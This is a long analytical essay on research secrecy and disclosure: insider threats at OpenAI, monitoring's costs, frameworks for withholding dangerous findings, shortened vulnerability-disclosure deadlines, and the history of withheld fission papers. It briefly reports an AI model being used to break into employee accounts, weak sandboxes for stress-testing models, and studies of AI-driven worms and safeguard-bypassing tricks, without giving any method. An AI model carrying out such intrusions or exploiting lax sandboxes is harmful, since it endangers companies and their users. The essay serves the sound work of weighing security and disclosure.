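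Stricter compartments might have kept some of the design from Hall. They would have kept less from Fuchs, because he needed to understand how the bomb worked to do his calculations. Compartments can keep people from learning about other projects, but not about the one they work on.

Groves's stricter system did not keep spies out of Oak Ridge either. George Koval, a Soviet agent whom Russia publicly honoured in 2007, monitored radiation there, a job that took him around much of the site. Safety staff often need to see what several teams are doing, so an employer must either loosen its compartments for them or make it harder for them to find hazards.

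### OpenAI's internal security

AI companies have also had to choose between letting staff discuss their work openly and restricting who knows what. OpenAI moved toward restriction in 2025, which it called "information tenting". According to a Financial Times report summarised by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, the company allowed fewer people to see new algorithms and products, and limited where staff could discuss them. It also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from connecting to outside networks without approval.

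OpenAI said Chinese competitors had targeted it. Wilkins suggested that it may also have feared an American competitor, Meta, which was reportedly offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million or more. Limiting what researchers know about other teams' projects would reduce what they could take to a new employer, which fingerprint scanners don't do.

In a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company still stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared an intruder could find it.

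OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work and kept much of the most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the shared repository contained only some of its code and no model weights. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, since ordinary code can still contain valuable insights.

The shared repository was dense and complicated, which may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, by the firm's account, reached the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

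Reuters also reported that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that the whole company could read. The same year, a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, shared a memo about the danger from China with some board members.

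The warnings matter for safety research as well as for trade secrets. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the sandboxes for their work, and the company did not always check whether the changes created weaknesses.

The accounts come mainly from unnamed people, and security worries are easy to recall after an arrest. OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem and says it invests heavily in protection. But it has since begun reviewing internal tools regularly, and in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the work.

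In late October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records. The two descriptions differ on the most important point, whether an outsider could read about the models.

### The recorder in the conference room

During a routine check on 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found the recorder that led to Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. The recorder was the size of a thumb, and someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the conference room's television.

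OpenAI then used its own AI product to work out who had put the recorder in the room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reported that the room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby. OpenAI installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*.

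A physical search exposed the device, and digital records then helped identify a suspect. He had allegedly run searches with OpenAI's internal AI tool. Investigators also found that someone had used a chatbot account in his wife's name to ask about building and hiding a recorder. They link that account to him because it shared identifiers with his own.

If the later allegations are true, the search came after most of the harm. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. At a hearing in November, they said one of his devices held 540 recordings, though only dozens were of OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that he allegedly uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, made transcripts with AI and photographed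 a confidential partnership document.

No court has yet tested these allegations. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the illegal-recording charge, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

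The evidence of foreign involvement is still thin. Prosecutors say he was in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, but that doesn't show that the officials asked for or received the recordings. In November the prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the later hearing, one prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer.

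The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. In October Tse had kept him in custody because he might not return to court. This time Tse remarked that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

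RAND's level 4 includes measures that might have helped, such as banning personal electronics from secure research areas and requiring some staff to report relationships that could put them under pressure. But people also discuss sensitive research in executive meeting rooms, which might not count as research areas. A company that protects only its laboratories and code would leave those conversations exposed.

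### Trust and research output

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Companies will be reluctant to adopt security measures that greatly slow research. There is some evidence about the size of this slowdown, but little of it comes from laboratories with dangerous secrets.

Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined studies of electronic monitoring, with 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. They found no sign that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, but the correlation was 0.11, so monitoring accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress. Workers had better attitudes when the employer was open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive.

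These results are a poor guide to how insider-threat monitoring affects security, because most of the employers were trying to make people work harder, not to stop leaks. They are more useful as a warning about morale, though the averages could understate the effect on AI researchers, who can easily find another job and often come from universities that value open discussion.

Monitoring may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American workers tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers attributed this to people who feel watched leaving enforcement of the rules to whoever is watching. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a secret, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that more surveillance always makes people behave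 better.

Another drawback of compartments is that they prevent people from meeting. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their research. Two scientists who attended the same session were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together than two who did not. Few pairs applied in either case, and the experiment's result was about applications, not discoveries. Still, many of the scientists had apparently missed possible collaborators even though they worked in the same city and for related institutions.

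The experiment supports Oppenheimer's view that some useful conversations depend on chance. But none of the scientists in it had a dangerous secret to leak, so it does not show that a company should let everyone discuss everything. A company can preserve more of these conversations by compartmentalizing only a few techniques and letting people talk freely about the rest. It then has to decide early which techniques are dangerous, often before the researchers understand what they have found.

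Damage to trust can also weaken security, because a security team learns much of what it knows from staff who report a strange approach or a colleague's odd behaviour, as Frits Veerman reported Khan's. People who expect the team to search their messages or punish an honest mistake have less reason to report anything.

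## How to decide whether to publish a dangerous finding

Vetting and monitoring can't contain a finding that its own authors put in a journal. Suppose a team discovers a cheap way to make a freely available AI model give competent weapons advice. The case for withholding the method rests on four premises:

1. The method would help attackers.
2. Attackers would not soon get it some other way.
3. Defenders would gain less from it than attackers.
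4. The team can keep it secret.

If any of these is false, withholding achieves little or does harm.

Reading about a technique is very different from being able to use it, which is a reason to doubt that the method would help attackers. The laser builders Collins studied had plenty of papers and still needed help from someone who had done the work. Publication can still be dangerous, because a paper has many readers and only needs to help a few of them, and it stays available while attackers' skills and tools improve.

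Researchers often justify publishing a dangerous finding by saying that someone else will publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject this argument because a whole field that accepts it will publish everything. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good way to set a common rule, but it is less persuasive to a team in a field without one, where withholding a finding may delay its release by only a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A hostile state may already know the method, but publication could still help many weaker groups.

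The best argument for publishing is that defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and a public warning may get many more people working on the problem. This argument is weak if no affordable fix exists, or if the team can privately tell the few people able to make one.

Secrets also leak, but secrecy may only have to last until a defence is ready. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret per year, as assumed earlier, five people would have only about a 1 percent chance of leaking it within three months.

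Researchers sometimes discuss these premises in their papers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. Its authors reasoned that their measurements would help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy the know-how from firms that sell this service. They published the measurements but withheld the templates for generating manipulative content. That seems sensible, although authors who want to publish have a reason to find such arguments convincing.

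### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, wanted a way to judge whether disclosing a piece of research would increase or reduce misuse. They start by considering what attackers would know without the disclosure. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves or get it from other attackers, so publication would help them little.

Other attackers can't use published research. They may not follow it or understand it, or a paper may describe only one step of a project that also takes money and other skills. Defensive research can also help attackers if they can adapt it for an attack. The design of a detector, for example, may show how to evade it.

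The attackers who gain most from a published finding are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what researchers release. A difficult insight mainly helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, while ready-made code helps people with little skill. A trained model's weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model.

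Defenders also gain little from knowledge they can't use or already have, such as a warning about an obvious danger. Disclosure does the most good when it brings in more people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and defenders can spread it easily. A company can fix a flaw in its own website in an afternoon, but fixing a flaw in a common office lock takes much longer because the locks have to be changed in every building.

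Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a software flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. So it usually helps to tell the software's maker first and the public later.

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, followed his field's habit of publishing flaws and published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and lock. He said the only simple and completely effective countermeasure was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some biological and nuclear knowledge is even less useful to defenders. Scientists have tried for decades to make an HIV vaccine without success, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge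 doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a fake voice, but someone would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers could train their systems to evade the detector.

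Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argued from examples and did not measure how often this happens. Some AI findings do resemble software flaws, though. If a trick gets past the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix the problem for everyone, which it can't do once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

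The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing.

### Deadlines for fixing software

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the software's maker privately and set a date for publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason not to delay it. From 2021, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed 90 days for a patch and another 30 for users to install it.

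In November 2026 the team abandoned this rule. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero will now publish flaws after 90 days even if no patch exists. The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero explained that AI helps attackers find the same flaws and turn patches into working attacks, and that the team now finds too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

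Anthropic announced a similar change three days later. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. A maker that is close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

A shorter deadline protects users only if software makers can meet it. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 published reports from a disclosure programme that gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. For the flaws that makers fixed, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Those makers may have been working to the deadline, since Google took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome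 browser. At that pace, Google would still have missed a 30-day deadline for more than half of those flaws.

Small volunteer projects may struggle most. Maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the reports that outsiders sent them in bulk, and *SoK* finds that this problem predates AI. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. That share will probably rise, since some of the reports were recent or may have been mistaken, but these figures weaken the assumption that defenders can quickly fix a flaw once they know about it.

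The *SoK* data also shows little sign that attacks now follow disclosure more quickly. This leaves the urgency of a 30-day deadline in some doubt, though attackers may change their habits before such averages show it. Software makers warned Project Zero that an immediate switch would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also feared that some makers would stop trying. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that maintainers would burn out and give up.

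Google and Anthropic disagree about how soon to publish the details of a flaw once a patch exists. Google's Project Zero no longer waits, because skilled attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days so that users can install the patch. Each policy makes sense for a different kind of attacker, because a detailed explanation adds little for an expert but may be what a less skilled attacker needs.

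### How long secrecy lasts

A simple model shows when the speed of rediscovery should affect the decision. If others rediscover a finding at a constant rate of *r* times a year, withholding it keeps it secret for an average of 1/*r* years. Suppose secrecy prevents *m* units of misuse a year and deprives defenders of *d* units of protection a year. The average gain from withholding is then (*m* − *d*)/*r*.

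With invented values of 10 for *m* and 4 for *d*, the results are as follows.

| | Rediscovery after six months on average (*r* = 2) | Rediscovery after ten years on average (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse avoided | 5 | 100 |
| Defensive benefit lost | 2 | 40 |
| Net gain from withholding | 3 | 60 |
| Net gain if *d* is 12 instead of 4 | −1 | −20 |
| Net gain if *d* is 4 and secrecy has a one-off cost of 10 | −7 | 50 |

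The decision to publish depends on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from the finding each year. Slower rediscovery raises the stakes, but it can't by itself turn a loss into a gain. If rediscovery would take ten years instead of six months, the stakes are twenty times larger, so keeping the finding secret does far more damage if defenders would have benefited more.

If secrecy has a one-off cost, such as setting up secure storage and a review committee, the decision to withhold a finding can depend on how soon others will rediscover it. If that cost is 10 and the net benefit of withholding is 10 − 4 = 6 per year, withholding is worthwhile only if the secret lasts longer than 10/6 years, or about 20 months. It isn't worthwhile for a team that expects a rival to publish within six months.

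In the model, whoever rediscovers the finding makes it public. An attacker would instead keep quiet and use it while defenders remained unaware, so the team's continued secrecy would protect nobody. The chance that someone rediscovers a finding within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. With *r* at 2, that is about 39 percent over 90 days and 15 percent over 30 days, and this difference is the argument for shorter deadlines. With *r* at 0.1, the risk over 90 days is only about 2 percent. Even then, the chance of rediscovery in the first year is roughly 10 percent, so a team can't assume it has ten safe years.

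Researchers have tried to measure rediscovery in software, with very different results. Defense Daily reported on a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, which took an average of 6.9 years to become public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7 percent of the flaws in their data, and 21.9 percent of those in Google's Android system, had more than one discoverer.

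The methods differ, and each can miss rediscoveries that matter. The Intercept (2017) reported that Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher, thought RAND should have compared its secret flaws with those in other secret collections, because people who report flaws for a reward look for different things than attackers do.

Even an accurate low rate of rediscovery has two possible explanations, according to a RAND slide in Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Flaws may be hard to find, so a secret one is fairly safe. Or software may contain so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one gives users little protection because an attacker can find another.

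AI has probably made these figures too low. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model when told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. So in May 2026, even with a strong hint, these models missed most of the flaws. But six flaws are a small sample, a longer search might have found more, and companies have since released stronger models.

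### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a secret that any one of many people might leak.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It can arise even when no team is selfish or reckless. Each team may overestimate or underestimate the value of publishing, but the team with the highest estimate decides for everyone, because the others can't undo its publication.

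The 65 percent figure is correct only if the teams make mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance of publication would stay at 10 percent.

The teams could help address this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know about one another, and discussing the finding could itself spread it.

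A team that can't consult others can still correct for its optimism. Bostrom and colleagues compare such a team to a bidder at an auction, who should realise that winning probably means having overestimated the item's value. The team can ask whether publishing would still look wise if every other team had decided against it. In one of their examples, a lone team should publish if it expects any benefit, but with four teams, each should require an expected benefit as large as the typical error in its estimate.

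Teams can also agree to defer to a law, a journal's rules or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can do what it thinks a majority would choose. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their calculations, even letting the tallest person decide worked nearly as well as the auction-style adjustment, because only one person's judgement could go wrong.

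The same problem can block harmless work. If ten reviewers must all approve a paper, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, they will block about 65 percent of harmless papers. Giving every reviewer a veto therefore replaces a bias toward publishing with an equally strong bias against it.

A more serious objection is that deference would have suppressed much of what people now admire. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, so advocates of restraint should point to specific harms rather than a general rule.

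Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They also suggest that a vote should sometimes include the people a decision affects, who might well have supported Ellsberg. They think scientists face less pressure to conform than they once did, because science rewards originality.

Deference is easier to justify when a finding poses a specific, serious and irreversible danger, though none of this shows that it is good for research in general. The people deciding also need to share the goal of preventing harm. The officials in Ellsberg's case had an interest in secrecy, so their agreement was poor evidence that secrecy served the public.

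### Between publication and silence

Researchers usually have options between publishing a dangerous finding in full and withholding it entirely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. At the restricted levels, researchers say publicly that they have withheld something and explain why in general terms.

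**Delay** works best when defenders can use the time to prepare. In 2025, Project Zero announced a trial that combined delay with an early warning. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the affected product and the disclosure deadline but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). Other companies that build on the product could then get ready to pass on the patch. But the warning also gives attackers a hint about where to search, which is more useful to them if they have AI tools that can search quickly.

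**Redaction** keeps dangerous details out of a paper that is otherwise public. It fails if readers can reconstruct the missing part or if the idea itself is the hazard. Authors may also treat it as enough on its own, but withholding code does nothing to help defenders, even though it may slow attackers down. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 withheld code or prompts. Only four of those also reported a weakness to someone who could fix it, controlled access to their material or gave defenders advice specific to language models.

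**Managed access** means publishing the general finding but giving the risky details only to approved applicants. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes such a system for automated research, in which anyone who shows dangerous intent instantly loses access. Whoever runs the system has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in important software. According to Tech Brew, the partners at first asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later adapted so that findings could reach more defenders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

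**Notifying defenders first** suits a finding that a known group can act on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of malicious programs that use AI to spread, reports that its team disclosed the threat to several Canadian government bodies before publishing. It adds that those conversations influenced what the team published and how they contained the work. Notifying defenders would be harder for a team with a new way to imitate voices, because almost everyone with a telephone would need the warning.

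**Not doing the research** is the only option that leaves nothing to leak. But it gives up any defence the work might have produced, and the team has to decide before it knows the result. It makes most sense when success would clearly help attackers and no defence is foreseeable. Researchers in a field can also pause work while they agree on rules, as American microbiologists did in 1974 with experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

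### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't find mistakes in work they can't see. Navaie checked ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. That is a tiny sample, and he coded the papers alone. But if published research gets so little checking, withheld research probably gets even less. A false alarm could lead other teams to spend years defending against a danger that doesn't exist, and a faulty defence could continue to look sound.

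Secrecy also leads teams to repeat one another's work, including failed experiments. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, lists reducing duplicate searches among Gold Eagle's purposes. Such a clearinghouse saves effort, but it also collects many unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it a valuable target.

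Researchers who withhold a finding may lose credit to a rival who publishes first. Anthropic partly solves this problem in its record of software flaws by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document, before it reveals a flaw. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they match what Anthropic committed to earlier. A hash could help a young researcher prove they made a finding first, but it would not replace a published paper when they apply for jobs.

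A company can also call a result hazardous because it is embarrassing or profitable. Selective access raises similar suspicions. The May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) relays concerns that Glasswing might illegally restrain competition by giving some firms a defensive tool that others lacked. A restriction that benefits a company commercially can also have a real safety reason, so the company's motives alone don't determine whether the restriction is justified.

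Navaie worries that an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". He proposes that the lead researcher share the decision with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The three would have to describe who could misuse the finding and how, estimate the harm, and consider milder restrictions. They would then choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log would list their names and the general reason for the restriction. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee would then review it. At least half of that committee's members would have to be new to the case.

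The procedure would make it harder to use vague safety concerns as an excuse for hiding a bad result, but it would also require more people to learn the dangerous details. If each person has a 1 percent risk of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, two more reviewers would raise the yearly chance of a leak by about two percentage points, which is a modest increase to accept for an independent check.

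## Withheld results in physics, cryptography and biology

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all withheld results that seemed dangerous, so we can look at what happened when they did. The evidence is incomplete, because we can't know how the Second World War would have gone if the withheld papers had been published, and historians can't study results that are still secret.

### Szilard's attempt to stop the fission papers

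The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. In a chain reaction, a neutron breaks up an atom's nucleus, which releases more neutrons that break up more nuclei. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share results in this area only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy, thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

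In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split, a process called fission. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so he thought it was cautious to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume that a chain reaction would work.

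On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but he did not mention that anyone wanted to keep it quiet. The French therefore had good reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

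The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi still disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and the journal agreed to delay publication.

The group then proposed a wider pact. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a competing laboratory in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to take part, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results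 from military experts.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report that the Washington laboratory had already announced the crucial result also contributed to the refusal. The laboratory had actually seen a different and much less important effect. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the pact.

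Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany who had read it warned their governments, which started official research. Weart thinks the estimate may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

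The delay lasted only about three weeks. The effect of a longer one is hard to judge, because *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens) describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. German physicists could also have measured the neutrons themselves, though few laboratories had both the equipment and a reason to try. A successful pact would probably have slowed the first government programmes, perhaps by months, but it could not have hidden the idea of a bomb, which prompted them.

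### Graphite, plutonium and the 1940 committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations. A government committee on uranium left the matter to the scientists.

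The most valuable result the physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret.

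Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never got enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians, including Mark Walker, have argued that German army researchers knew impurities might explain the bad result and judged purer graphite too expensive. Germany also decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Keeping the figure secret probably denied the German programme a shortcut, but it may not have affected the outcome.

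The secrecy also misled friendly scientists. The French team had chosen heavy water too, and took that preference to Britain when it fled there in 1940. British researchers then regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley scientists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reported the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected it with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same conclusion as Turner in a secret report. The Germans had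 therefore lacked Turner's idea for about two months, although they never had a working reactor in which to use it.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested at the Berkeley letter, and their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a system of review. Editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which mailed them to specialists for comment, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Breit had no legal power over anyone. He promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

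The committee succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had fewer people to persuade. Physicists in the other leading countries were already withholding results, so he only needed Americans to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal.

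The papers did not appear until 1946, according to APS News (2024), a publication of the American Physical Society. In March of that year, the editor of the *Physical Review* warned a colleague that printing them might attract criticism. The letters reporting the discovery of plutonium also came out only after the war, according to Inference (2021). The committee could not stop people like Klaus Fuchs, who later carried secrets out of Los Alamos in person.

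### The missing papers

In 1940 the *Physical Review* published a short report by two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, who had found that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

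Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb. He wrote to senior officials and, in April 1942, to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. Bostrom would call this a signalling hazard.

The silence had other possible explanations. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Germany gave Americans a reason to ignore a Soviet paper. Flerov guessed correctly, but his letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies had obtained reports on the British bomb project by the autumn of 1941, which were better evidence than a gap in a journal. Stalin's government approved a small research programme in September 1942.

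Breit's committee could have made the gap in publications less obvious by encouraging well-known physicists to keep publishing on harmless questions, but that would have taken time from their urgent work. Still, Flerov could infer from the silence only that a project probably existed, not that graphite worked or how to make plutonium.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced the article together from public sources, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons.

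The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private person works it out, a principle often called "born secret". In March 1979 a federal judge barred The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works while the government's case against it went ahead. He reasoned that a court could later lift a mistaken ban, but might not be able to undo the harm if the article helped to spread the bomb.

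The government then struggled to keep other information on the subject secret. A researcher for the defence found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, after officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public information about weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

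The injunction delayed one article by about six months. It also showed publicly that an obscure magazine had got something important right, which made the article much more useful to foreign weapons designers, who would otherwise have had little reason to trust it.

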